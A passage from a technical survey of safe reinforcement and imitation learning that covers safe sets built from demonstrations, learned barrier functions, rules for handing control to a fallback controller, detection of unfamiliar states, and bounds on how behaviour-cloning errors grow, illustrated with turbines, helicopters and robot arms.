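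| Nearby states call for the same action | None, since the ten-step clone eventually leaves the safe range from every start |
| The machine is linear, and the recording ends at rest at 0 | Every state from 0 to 1 |
| The machine's equation is known exactly | The whole safe range |
| The teacher's rule is linear | The whole safe range |

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) treats a learned model as reliable only on the expert's own trajectories, because nobody can guarantee in advance how it will generalise without further assumptions. The Simulation Lemma has a similar limit, because its bound becomes useless once a policy leaves the states that are modelled well.

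Some assumptions in the table are easier to check than others. Engineers can test an equation for the machine against its physics, at least roughly. The assumption that the teacher follows a linear rule is harder to justify, especially for a human, and ten pairs from one side of zero can't show whether the teacher would follow the same rule on the other side.

### Safe sets from completed runs

If the equation is known, even one completed run can provide a control-invariant set of states. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, collect all the states from runs that ended at a chosen resting point and call them the *sampled safe set*. This set is control-invariant because every state in it has a recorded action that leads to a state in the set.

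Their controller uses *model predictive control*. At each step it plans N steps ahead with a model, takes the first action of the plan and then plans again. They also require every plan to end on a state in the sampled safe set, so the controller never runs out of valid plans. After it takes the first action, the rest of the plan is still valid, and adding the action recorded at the plan's endpoint makes it N steps long again.

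A planner of this kind can recover the small machine from states where the clone failed. From −0.3, it can apply u = 0.61, land exactly on the recorded state 0.25 and follow the teacher from there. From −1, it needs two steps. The teacher's run never went below zero, but it didn't need to, because the planner can compute its own path to the run.

Rosolia and Borrelli need just one successful run to begin, and it doesn't have to be a good one. For a racing car, they suggest a very slow lap. The drawback of basing a fallback on such a lap is that a car sliding at full speed may be many steps away from any state in it, so the planner would have to look far ahead.

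The proof's more serious requirement is that the real machine does exactly what the model predicts, with no disturbances. A demonstration can't supply such a model. The controller must also bring the machine exactly onto one of a finite number of recorded points, and choosing among them makes the planning problem hard to solve even for a linear machine.

*Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017) removes the need to land on a recorded point if the machine is linear and its limits are convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted values is also permitted. The safe set then includes every weighted average of recorded states. For example, 0.75 is halfway between the recorded states 1 and 0.5. The average of their actions is −0.525, which takes the machine to 0.375, halfway between the states that followed them. This works for any linear machine, even if its coefficients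 are unknown. A second recording, starting from −1, would extend the safe set to the whole safe range.

The simulated turbine is nonlinear because its next humming level depends on fuel multiplied by humming, so averaging two safe manoeuvres could produce an unsafe one.

Disturbances make a single run less informative. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) extends the convex safe set to linear machines with disturbances, and Thananjeyan extends the approach to nonlinear ones. Thananjeyan's safe set contains every state that the machine could have reached under any permitted sequence of disturbances. If w = 0.1 and the teacher starts at 1, the machine could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 after one step, from 0.1 to 0.4 after two, and from −0.2 to 0.2 in the long run. A recording contains one state from each of these ranges. Calculating the rest requires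 a known model, known limits on the disturbances, and a goal region that the machine can stay in despite them.

Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, tried to work without a known model of the system. They trained several neural networks to predict the system, starting with data from a safe but poor controller. Their method plans with a band of possible states around each predicted path and changes the learner's action if a band would cross a limit. It caused significantly fewer violations than comparable reinforcement learning methods. Violations fell to zero when they added a rough model of the system from prior knowledge, which suggests that the controller's data alone left gaps.

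The region where the machine comes to rest can be small if the fallback is good at reaching it. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated vehicle has a small base set with its own controller, and a separately trained backup policy steers the vehicle into it. The paper compares the states from which this worked with a reachability calculation on a grid of 256 by 241 points, all at 5 metres per second. With three seconds to reach the base set, the backup policy succeeded from 98.18 per cent of the points calculated to be safe. This policy was trained without a demonstration. To give a policy cloned from demonstrations the same reach, a teacher would have to show arrivals from many directions.

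### When one trajectory determines a linear machine

If a machine is linear but its coefficients are unknown, a single trajectory can reveal them all. The general form is

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

where x has n components, u has m, and A and B are unknown matrices. De Persis and Tesi (2019), in *Formulas for Data-driven Control*, write each recorded step as a column, with the action above the state. The resulting table has n + m rows. Their condition is that it has rank n + m, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The recording then fits only one pair of matrices A and B, and an engineer can calculate from it every linear feedback rule that makes the machine settle.

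The engineer can ensure this in advance if the machine is *controllable*, meaning that suitable actions can steer it to any state. The actions must be *persistently exciting* of order n + 1, meaning that no single linear relation holds for every run of n + 1 consecutive actions. This takes at least (m + 1)n + m steps, which is three for the small machine and 14 for De Persis and Tesi's example, an unstable chemical reactor with four state variables and two inputs. From a simulation with 15 random actions on each input, they calculated a rule that stabilised the reactor.

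By this standard, 324 transitions would be plenty for a small linear plant if the teacher acted at random, but teachers don't. On the small machine, the row of actions is −0.7 times the row of states, so the table has rank 1 instead of 2, however long the recording is. The same happens on any linear machine if the teacher follows a fixed linear rule. The helicopter pilot who swept each control through its range for the autorotation project provided much better data for this purpose than a pilot flying smoothly would have.

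A recording that fails the rank condition can still be useful for learning a fallback. Research that began with *Data informativity* (2019) examines instead whether one controller works for every machine that could have produced the data. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, a later overview by van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023), gives the exact condition for stabilising a linear machine from noise-free data. The recorded states must point in n independent directions, and some combination of the recorded steps must give a feedback rule that makes the machine settle.

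The small machine meets this condition. Write its equation as x′ = ax + bu. The recording shows only that a − 0.7b = 0.5, which is true for a = 1.2 and b = 1, but also for a = 4 and b = 5. Under a rule u = kx, the next state is

x′ = (0.5 + b(0.7 + k))x

If k = −0.7, the unknown b disappears and x halves at every step on every machine that fits the recording. For any other k, some value of b makes the machine unstable. For example, u = −1.2x would bring the true machine to zero in one step, but if a were 4 and b were 5, it would double x and reverse its sign at every step. A fallback guaranteed to work must therefore copy the teacher, even if another rule would work faster on the true machine.

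Van Waarde and colleagues also give an example with two state variables and one input. Two recorded steps are enough to determine a stabilising rule, although identifying the machine would take at least three. In another of their examples, every machine that fits the data can be stabilised, but no single rule stabilises all of them, so an engineer with such data would know that a stabilising rule exists but not which one it is.

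Knowing part of the equation makes the condition easier to meet. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) considers the case where B is known, which might happen if engineers understand the valves but not the process. On the small machine, an engineer who knows that b = 1 can work out that a = 1.2 from a single recorded step, and can then choose a quicker rule than the teacher's.

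Noise makes the condition harder to interpret because a human teacher never follows a rule exactly, so the computed rank will usually be n + m. *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control* (2022) describes a simulation with three recordings of 50 steps, each with the same small noise. The actions varied 100 times more strongly in the strongest recording than in the weakest. Control became worse as the smallest singular value of the data fell. This value measures how far the rows are from depending on each other, and a smooth, skilled teacher keeps it close to zero. Engineers should therefore check its size relative to the noise as well as the rank.

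A machine may also break a safety limit before it settles. In the two-variable example, the stabilising rule's first step takes the machine from (1, 1) to (0, 1.5), which would break a limit of 1.2 on the second variable. The rank condition also gives no guarantee for nonlinear machines. The straight-line model of the turbine in the previous section fitted its recording exactly but was dangerously wrong at high fuel.

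### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

For nonlinear machines, control engineers often describe a safe region with a *control barrier function* h(x), which is positive inside the region, zero on its edge and negative outside. In every state, some action must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The machine may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge h can no longer fall. The region is therefore control-invariant, and a controller that always picks an action satisfying the condition stays inside it.

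Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn h from a teacher's data for machines whose equations are known. They proceed as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius ε around each recorded state. Together the balls form the region that the data represent, and all of it must lie within the safety limits.
2. Sample points in a thin layer around this region and treat them as unsafe, even if they are not. A computer can do this without the teacher.
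3. Find a smooth function h that is clearly positive at recorded states well inside the region and clearly negative in the layer.
4. Require the teacher's own action at each recorded state to satisfy the barrier condition with some margin to spare.

The condition must also hold between the recorded states, because the machine will visit those states too. Robey and colleagues ensure this with *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a quantity can change with distance. If the condition holds with margin γ at a recorded state, and its value changes by at most L per unit of distance, then it holds everywhere within γ/L of that state. The recorded states must therefore be dense enough that ε ≤ γ/L. Similar conditions apply to the values of h itself, both inside the region and in the layer. If all these conditions hold, h is a valid barrier function on the region.

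They checked every condition in an example with two state variables. The spacing ε was 0.0167 and the margin in the barrier condition was 0.01, so the condition's value could change by at most 0.6 per unit of distance. The data were three circular paths and many short runs leading towards them from both sides. The certified region was a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of about 0.4, although every state with both coordinates at most 1 was safe. Runs that started well outside the ring also moved into it, but the proof doesn't cover them.

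One demonstration falls far short of this density. Covering a region of width r in d dimensions takes on the order of (r/ε)^d points. At the spacing in this example, a region one unit wide needs about 3,600 points in two dimensions and about 2 × 10²¹ in twelve, the number of variables in the simulated helicopter's state. Robey and colleagues point out that demonstrations shrink the problem by concentrating on the states that matter. But one trajectory is a line, so the balls around it cover only a thin tube. For a test with two aircraft that had to avoid each other, the researchers generated expert runs from 400 random starting positions.

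The teacher's actions matter too. Near the edge of the region, h is almost zero, so only an action that holds h steady or increases it can meet the condition. Robey and colleagues therefore advise having the teacher show how to move away from danger, which a driver who always stays in the middle of the road never does. Powerful controls also help because they let the teacher turn away more sharply.

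*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement for an exact model but keeps the density and smoothness conditions. It allows errors in both the model and the measurements, as long as the engineer can bound their size. The paper tests the method on a driving simulator with camera images.

*Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) gets a barrier function from one demonstration. It uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "reach the goal and never touch an obstacle". A robustness measure is a number that shows how comfortably a run meets the requirement. Because this number can change only gradually, we can also learn about nearby runs from one good one. No simulated or real robot hit an obstacle in the tests, though two of the real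 ones ran out of time before reaching the goal. The formal requirement supplies much of what other methods have to learn from data, so the result doesn't show that one demonstration would be enough without it.

Two papers from 2026 apply invariant sets to robots that learn by imitation and have no known model. *TAIL-Safe* estimates the region from which a trained policy can finish its task. This region is only approximately control-invariant, and the quality of the approximation is limited by the learned Q function used to estimate it.

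Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, define the region by the robot's camera images. They take positions close to the demonstrated ones, generate the image the camera would record from each, and keep those where the goal is visible and resembles the policy's training images. If the robot is about to leave this region, a recovery controller changes its action just enough to keep it inside. They tested an imitation policy on a real arm that sorted sweets, with new starting positions, disturbances during the run and unfamiliar objects on the table. The policy succeeded in 45 per cent of runs without the recovery controller and 83 per cent with it.

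Ahmed and colleagues used 40 to 45 demonstrations per setting on the real arm and 110 to 120 in simulation. They assume that the arm can move in any direction from any position, so it can easily turn back at the edge of the region. This lets them draw the region around whatever looks familiar. A car sliding on ice can't turn back at the edge, so its region has to account for its speed and leave it room to stop.

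## When to hand control to the fallback

A fallback has to take over while it can still prevent a failure. Suppose the car in the icy car park is travelling at 4 m/s, 8 metres from the wall, and needs 6 metres to stop under maximum braking. It can still stop in time. But if the learner holds that speed for one more second, the car will be 4 metres from the wall, and no fallback will be able to prevent a crash.

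Checking only the present state would have let this happen. The check has to be whether the fallback could still save the car from the state that the proposed action leads to. Checking this before acting requires either a model of the machine or data from earlier rescues.

### Estimating safety from earlier rescues

Whenever the learner tried a new action and reached an unknown state, the fallback took over, and Hans and colleagues recorded the lowest reward from that action onward. Each case produced a sample (s, a, r_min) containing the state, the action and that lowest reward. The safety function uses these samples to estimate r_min for an untried action, and the learner rejects the action if the estimate is below the threshold τ.

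For the turbine, the estimate came from a quadratic function of fuel f and humming h:

r_min ≈ c₁f + c₂h + c₃f² + c₄h² + c₅fh + c₆

The algorithm fitted the six coefficients by least squares to nearby samples, each time it needed an estimate.

The quantity being estimated is close to the one in the worst-reward equation, but it assumes that the fallback π chooses every later action. In a deterministic system,

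R_min(s, a) = min[ R(s, a, s′), R_min(s′, π(s′)) ]

This equation uses π(s′) where the worst-reward equation uses the best possible action. R_min therefore cannot exceed the best obtainable worst reward, and it is much lower when the fallback is poor.

For example, suppose the turbine's fuel is 0.65 and its humming is 2.0, and the learner proposes to increase the fuel. The next reward will be 1.68. If the pre-specified rule then takes over, the lowest reward during the rescue is 0.09, well above the threshold of −1. If the slow fallback from the earlier illustration takes over instead, waiting an extra step at fuel 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, the lowest reward is −1.65, which is below the threshold. A correct safety function would therefore permit the action with the pre-specified rule and forbid it with the slow fallback.

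This is cautious as long as the estimates are accurate, but accuracy is hard to ensure near the threshold. If exploration has been safe, none of the samples has a value below −1. The safety function must therefore predict fatal outcomes from samples that contain none.

BurnSim makes this easier because, near the threshold, the worst moment of a prompt rescue comes at fuel 0.50, and the reward at that moment is a quadratic function of the humming at the start. A quadratic fitted to safe rescues from one fuel level therefore stays accurate somewhat beyond the threshold. This may not hold for other machines. Hans and colleagues list estimating the safety function's error as an open question.

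### Exploring outward in levels

The estimates are more trustworthy if the learner never moves far beyond its samples. Hans and colleagues did this by giving each state a level. The starting state has level 0. If the learner tries an action in a state of level l and reaches a new state, the new state gets level l + 1. New states that the fallback passes through get the level of the state where the fallback took over. The learner tries every permitted action at one level before moving to the next, and stops when no permitted actions remain or it has enough data.

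Suppose exploration starts with the turbine humming at zero fuel, and the learner's first new action is to increase the fuel. This leads to an unknown state, so the pre-specified fallback takes over. It raises the fuel to 0.45 and then lowers it to 0.40, which returns the turbine to a state it has already visited. All the new states have level 1, because only one exploratory action was needed to reach them.

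Above 0.45, this fallback always reduces the fuel, so every further increase is exploratory and adds a level. Fuel 0.50 first appears at level 2. Fuel 0.85, where the uninterrupted climb described earlier reached its last recoverable state, first appears at level 9. By then, the learner has already observed the fallback recover from lower fuel settings.

### Measuring distance from known states

PI-SRL, the case-based method described earlier, calls the teacher only when the distance d from the current state to the nearest stored case exceeds a threshold θ. García and Fernández, who invented PI-SRL, acknowledge in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that this may be too late. A helicopter could be about to crash by the time it enters an unknown state, and the teacher's advice would then only postpone the accident.

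Their new algorithm, PR-SRL, replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. At each step, the teacher acts with probability

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = k(d/θ − 1) + 1

and otherwise the learner acts, with some exploratory noise. (The printed equation has the opposite sign in front of the final 1, but the paper's description and results fit this version.) The parameter k controls how sharply the risk rises. With k = 6, the teacher acts about 1 per cent of the time in a state that exactly matches a stored case, 12 per cent of the time at half the threshold distance, 73 per cent at the threshold and 98 per cent at one and a half times the threshold. With k = 1, the teacher acts half the time even in a state that matches a stored case.

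The final 1 in the formula for x shifts the curve towards shorter distances, so the teacher acts sooner. In helicopter runs of 6,000 steps with k = 12 and no shift, the teacher acted in about 483 known states per run, and the learner acted in about 122 unknown ones. With the shift, the teacher acted in 739 known states and the learner in 47 unknown ones.

García and Fernández tested PR-SRL for 5,000 runs on the simulated helicopter and 100 on the business game, and repeated each helicopter experiment ten times. With the shift, and with k set to 1, 3 or 6, there were no crashes or bankruptcies. Failures appeared at k = 12, where the curve starts to resemble PI-SRL's sudden switch. The lowest values of k made the learner so cautious that its final performance suffered, but at k = 6 it did about as well as PI-SRL.

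PR-SRL also starts with an empty memory, whereas PI-SRL first clones the teacher. This can't explain the difference in safety, because PI-SRL failed about as often with an empty memory as it did after cloning the teacher.

PI-SRL calls the teacher in every unknown state and never in a known one, so it makes no mistakes by the paper's count. But it crashed the helicopter more often than PR-SRL with k = 6, even when PR-SRL used the unshifted curve and sometimes failed to call the teacher in unknown states. Some of PR-SRL's calls in known states, which the paper counts as needless, must therefore have been useful. A known state can still be dangerous, and an earlier call gives the teacher more time.

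The gradual rule also helped when the teacher sometimes crashed. PR-SRL couldn't avoid every failure, but it had far fewer than PI-SRL and fewer than the teacher.

Testing a value of k that is too high can break the machine, so García and Fernández suggest starting with k = 1 and very little exploratory noise, then raising k step by step until the learner performs well enough. Their results don't guarantee that k = 6 is safe on another machine. The rule still ignores where the learner's action would lead.

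### Simulating the rescue before acting

With a model of the machine, the check can be much more direct. Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, use it to keep a robot arm from hitting itself, its table or moving objects. At every step, a tenth of a second long, their system does the following:

1. The learner proposes an action.
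2. A physics simulator performs that action and then lets the fallback control the arm for N further steps.
3. If the simulated arm hits nothing, the real arm performs the learner's action.
4. Otherwise, the real arm performs the fallback's action instead.

The fallback's action in step 4 is safe if the simulator is accurate, because it belongs to the rescue that passed the check one step earlier. The arm then has up to N steps to find another action that passes. The fallback must also work from the first state.

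They tested the check on a learner that chose its actions at random. In one environment, a space station and an asteroid orbited the arm predictably. In another, balls flew at it from random directions. The table shows the average time until a collision, and the computing time for the first environment as a share of the time simulated:

| Look-ahead with the fallback | Orbiting objects | Random balls | Computing time |
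|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.7 s | 3.6 s | 38% |
| 0.1 s | 6.8 s | 10.4 s | 48% |
| 0.5 s | 170.4 s | 64.1 s | 119% |
| 2 s | over 2,000 s | 160.3 s | 235% |
| 3 s | over 2,000 s | 116.3 s | 303% |

Looking ahead a single step hardly helped, because the arm needs longer than that to dodge. Looking further ahead helped a great deal when the objects were predictable. With the balls, looking ahead three seconds gave a worse result than two. The simulator can't predict where the next ball will come from, so a single simulated future becomes less informative the further it extends.

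The quality of the fallback also mattered. Kiemel and colleagues tried simple braking as the fallback. A stopped arm can't hit the table, but it also can't avoid moving objects. With this fallback, the arm collided after an average of 13.9 seconds with the orbiting objects and 21.3 seconds with the balls.

Looking even half a second ahead took more than half a second to compute. They therefore trained a *risk network* on many simulated rescues to estimate the probability that the fallback will fail. It needed only about 9 to 19 per cent of real time. Its input could be the current state alone, the current state with the proposed action, or a forecast of the next state. With only the current state, the network tended to intervene too late, as in the car park. The forecast gave the longest time between collisions for a given rate of intervention, but it requires knowing where the obstacles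 will be.

A risk network is very similar to the safety function in the turbine study, since both learn from the outcomes of earlier rescues by a particular fallback. The important difference is that Kiemel and colleagues could also train on failed rescues, because their collisions happened in a simulator.

They trained their fallback by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, starting from random states. The check would work equally well with a fallback learned from a teacher, but it would need a model that is accurate along the whole rescue. A model fitted to the teacher's recording may not be accurate enough.

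### Ending the rescue somewhere safe

A simulated rescue that avoids harm for two seconds might still fail in the third second. RLBUS, the method in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore requires each rescue to end in a base set, a small set of states where a simple controller can keep the system forever. A state counts as recoverable if at least one of several fallbacks can reach a base set in time without breaking a limit on the way.

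The method starts with fallbacks designed by hand and trains a neural network as an additional one. The network's reward for each simulated rescue is the smallest safety margin along the way, including the final margin for being inside a base set. The network may be useless at first, but this does no harm because the check relies on the other fallbacks. As the network improves, the system can recover from more states.

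The test used a simulated pendulum balancing upside down with a limited motor. The two designed fallbacks could hold it upright or at 90 degrees, but the best-rewarded position, about 46 degrees from upright, was outside the region from which they could recover. After 100 rounds of training, the enlarged region included that position. The learner earned more reward than with the two designed fallbacks alone and had no safety violations during training, while an ordinary learner without the check had several.

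This design is useful for a plant that already has a safe but clumsy controller. Engineers can keep that controller and add a fallback learned from a teacher, so a mistake in the fallback needn't shrink the explorable region. However, the guarantee assumes they know the plant's equations, and a pendulum with two state variables is an easy case.

*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) applies the check to whole manoeuvres. The system first plans a cautious backup trajectory that stays safe for every permitted value of the unknown quantities, such as air drag. It then plans several detours that would reveal more about those quantities, each of which must rejoin the backup trajectory at a set time.

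The system rejects a detour if any permitted drag or disturbance could push the aircraft out of the safe region on the way, or if the detour would take the mission's total cost over budget. It picks the remaining detour with the largest predicted gain in knowledge, with a preference for short ones. If none remain, it follows the backup trajectory.

They tested this on two simulated quadrotors, capping the mission cost at 110 per cent of the cost without exploration. The first quadrotor had one unknown drag coefficient. A six-second detour helped cut the range of possible values by 88 per cent, and the mission cost fell to 82.5 per cent of the cost without exploration. The second had two unknown coefficients and a narrow corridor to fly through. Many detours failed the safety check there. The ranges shrank by 34 and 88.8 per cent, and the mission cost fell to 81.3 per cent. Exploration lowered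 the cost because the aircraft could plan less cautiously once it knew its drag better.

The safety proof requires knowing the form of the equations and bounds on the unknown coefficients and disturbances, as well as measuring the state perfectly. Planning a backup trajectory also takes between 0.1 and 1 second. That is fast enough for Naveed and colleagues, who decide on a manoeuvre every few seconds, but too slow for a controller that has to react to each gust of wind.

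### Detecting unfamiliar states

If engineers have only a teacher's recordings, they can train a detector of unfamiliar states and hand control to the fallback when the detector gives a warning. But if the fallback is learned from the same recordings, it has no data for those unfamiliar states either. The warning therefore has to come while the machine is still in a familiar state but about to leave the familiar ones.

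Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train a detector of unfamiliar states on camera images from safe demonstrations alone. The detector is a barrier function that is positive in familiar states and negative elsewhere. To get examples of unfamiliar states, they clone the teacher's policy, pick actions to which the clone assigns low probability, and use a learned model to predict the state one step later.

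The finished system changes the learner's action as little as it can while still satisfying the barrier condition. In one simulated test, a robot crossed a room with an obstacle in the middle. In another, a car drove along a corridor with sharp corners. The comparison method accepts an action only if the clone considers it likely enough. "Intervention" is the total squared change to the learner's actions:

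| Method | Robot: time in collision | Robot: intervention | Car: time in collision | Car: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Clone, loose threshold | 35.6% | 85.6 | 21.9% | 713.8 |
| Clone, medium threshold | 13.9% | 146.4 | 14.4% | 726.7 |
| Clone, strict threshold | 2.5% | 189.1 | 8.8% | 750.8 |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 109.2 | 1.6% | 278.1 |

(For the robot, time outside the room counts as time in collision.)

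The three clone rows show that a loose threshold misses dangerous actions, while a strict one interferes with harmless ones. The barrier function led to fewer collisions than the strictest clone and intervened less. This is probably because its decision depends on where an action leads, while the clone only compares the action with what the teacher would have done. For example, a sharp turn in the middle of an empty room may be unlike the teacher, but it doesn't endanger anything.

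The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clone. It tried 200 random alternatives at each step and, if none was acceptable, let the learner's original action through, whereas a real fallback would have taken over. Castañeda and colleagues say that their method has no safety guarantee, because training enforces the barrier condition only at individual points. The data were also plentiful, with 5,000 short runs for the robot and 450 for the car.

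Detectors that rely on a learned model can also fail when the model makes a wrong prediction that looks familiar. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose model was trained without any examples of the car entering a forbidden area. When the model predicted the result of driving into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it. A detector that examined only the predicted state would have given no warning, because that state looked familiar.

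UNISafe measures the uncertainty of the step instead. It trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and compares their predictions. If the predictions differ by more than a threshold ε, the step counts as a failure, just like a collision. Using the discounted reachability equation described earlier, the fallback learns to avoid both kinds of failure, so it steers back towards familiar states before the uncertainty gets too high.

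UNISafe sets ε using *conformal prediction*, which picks a threshold from the scores of held-out data. If the engineer chooses an error rate of 5 per cent, the method ensures that at least 95 per cent of familiar steps score below ε, provided that new familiar runs resemble the held-out ones. This limits needless handovers but not missed ones, because there are no examples of truly unfamiliar steps to test against. The steps within a run depend on each other, so the calibration treats each run as one unit and needs many separate runs. Seo and colleagues report that UNISafe prevented failures in three camera-based tasks, including one in which a person steered a real robot arm in a game of Jenga.

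How to balance the two errors depends on how bad each one is. Suppose an accident is as bad as 1,000 needless handovers. Control should then pass to the fallback whenever the learner's action has more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an accident that the fallback would prevent. Few detectors can estimate such small probabilities reliably. Intervening more often can also improve safety only a little. When Kiemel and colleagues doubled the initial rate of intervention in the ball environment from 15 to 30 per cent, the trained arm reached 0.52 targets per second instead of 0.70, while the average time to a collision rose only from 69 to 89 seconds.

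A threshold chosen in advance also can't account for changes as the machine wears. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a method that keeps comparing the model's predictions with what happens. It uses the errors to update a range of possible outcomes and judges each action by the worst outcome in that range. The paper reports better safety than existing methods in simulation and on hardware. However, the machine must survive some wrong predictions before the range can widen.

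## Failures when demonstrations are sparse, and their remedies

Even if the fallback takes over in time, it may do the wrong thing when it has learned from only one or a few recordings. Something important may never have occurred while the teacher was in control, small copying errors may grow, or a planner may misjudge actions the teacher never tried. Most remedies need something a finished recording can't supply, such as further runs of the machine or a teacher who can still answer questions.

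### Events that never happened during the recording

Suppose a valve sticks in 5 per cent of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that none of n recordings shows it sticking is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. Engineers therefore need 59 recordings for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the valve stick at least once. They need 299 for an event that happens in 1 per cent of runs, and 2,995 for one that happens in 0.1 per cent.

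One example of the event may not be enough, because it shows only one way of responding. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least five examples of the sticking valve, engineers need 181 recordings.

A longer recording helps only with events that can occur anew at any step. A disturbance with a 1 per cent chance of occurring at each step has a 96 per cent chance of appearing in a recording of 324 steps. But the weather or fuel quality may stay the same for a whole run, in which case even a long recording of that run contains only one sample of it.

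The calculation also has to use the rate at which a situation occurs in the teacher's runs. If a careful teacher encounters a situation in 0.1 per cent of runs and the exploring learner encounters it in 5 per cent, engineers need 2,995 recordings of the teacher, not the 59 calculated from the learner's rate.

Engineers can stage a known event instead of waiting for it. In the autorotation project, the pilot deliberately flew ten minutes of autorotations, the maneuver used when an engine fails. Staging requires extra recordings and some risk, and it works only for events someone has anticipated. For other events, the best protection a single recording allows is a wide safety margin, which is one more reason to choose the plan with the highest worst-case reward.

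### How fast copying errors grow

García and Fernández's simple helicopter clone crashed constantly despite its 600,000 stored cases, because its small errors added up. Theorists' calculations of how fast such errors can grow differ widely.

The classic result is by Ross and Bagnell, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it. A run has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the teacher visits, the clone chooses a different action from the teacher with average probability ε. Then

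clone's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of later steps an error can spoil. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound on the extra cost is 10, even though the clone copies 999 out of 1,000 actions. If each error spoiled only its own step, the bound would be 0.1.

Growth of this kind does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite the case of a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The program receives the correct previous item during training, but its own last prediction when in use. With the same values of T and ε, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes instead of 0.1.

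Errors do less harm if they are easy to undo. Let u be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If engineers measure ε in the states that the clone itself visits, the extra cost is at most uTε. In the example, the bound is 0.3 if the teacher can always recover at a cost of 3. In a critical state, however, one wrong action can make damage unavoidable, and u may then be as large as the number of steps left. Fallbacks often start in such states, so engineers can't assume that u is small.

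Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic growth disappears under four conditions:

- Training uses the *logarithmic loss*, which rewards the clone for giving the recorded actions a high probability.
- The teacher's exact policy is among the candidates that the algorithm can choose.
- The teacher always takes the same action in the same state.
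- The clone uses the same parameters at every step, so a longer run doesn't give it more to learn.

The clone's total reward then falls short of the teacher's by at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward of a run, |Π| the number of candidate policies, n the number of recordings and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the run matters only through R. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. If the whole run can earn only a fixed amount, the shortfall doesn't grow at all.

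The proof starts from the fact that the clone and the teacher visit the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point during a run is therefore the same whichever one is in control, and the loss is at most R times that chance.

This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound, which uses only the average error rate and so has to allow for errors scattered across runs. With T = 100, an average of 0.001 could mean that 10 per cent of runs contain one wrong action each, or that 0.1 per cent of runs are wrong at every step. If one wrong action can ruin a run, the extra cost could be 10 in the first case but only 0.1 in the second. The logarithmic loss directly limits the share of runs that contain any error.

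Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. When total rewards were scaled to be comparable, the clones did no worse on long runs than on short ones.

With a single recording (n = 1), though, their formula is useless because it gives a bound above 5R for any set of candidates, while the clone can't lose more than R. If the teacher is inconsistent, as human operators usually are, and every step earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the run's length.

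### Continuous actions

All these bounds depend on how often the clone's action differs from the teacher's. If the action is a valve position, the clone will practically never match it exactly, so ε is 1 and the bounds guarantee nothing. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures the size of the errors and finds that they can grow exponentially.

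The small machine from the discussion of coverage, x′ = 1.2x + u, shows how this can happen. Suppose the recording contains only states within 0.001 of rest. The teacher's action there is −0.7x, so a clone that does nothing has an error of at most 0.0007 in every recorded state. But when the clone takes over at 0.001, the deviation grows by 20 per cent at each step, and the machine leaves the safe range after 38 steps.

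Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for machines that are unstable without control, every method that learns only from recordings can have errors that grow like 2ᵀ over T steps in the worst case, up to a ceiling. At that rate, twenty steps multiply the error by about a million.

Errors can grow exponentially even on machines that settle when nobody touches the controls. The proof uses two such machines whose teachers produce identical recordings. Each teacher steadies his own machine, but his corrections would destabilise the other. A simple smooth clone that matches the recordings must therefore destabilise at least one of the machines. In the worst case, the error grows by at least 5 per cent per step, or a factor of about 130 over 100 steps.

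This is less worrying for a fallback, which only has to protect the machine, not imitate the teacher. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that doing nothing would keep both machines stable. Their result for unstable machines is still a concern, because doing nothing would not keep those machines stable.

The different rates of growth thus belong to different situations:

| Situation | Possible growth of the extra cost with run length |
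|---|---|
| Only the average rate of wrong actions is known | With the square of the length |
| Consistent teacher, logarithmic loss, the same parameters at every step, teacher's policy among the candidates | In proportion to the length if every step earns a reward |
| Continuous actions, unknown machine, recordings that cover few directions | Exponential in the worst case |

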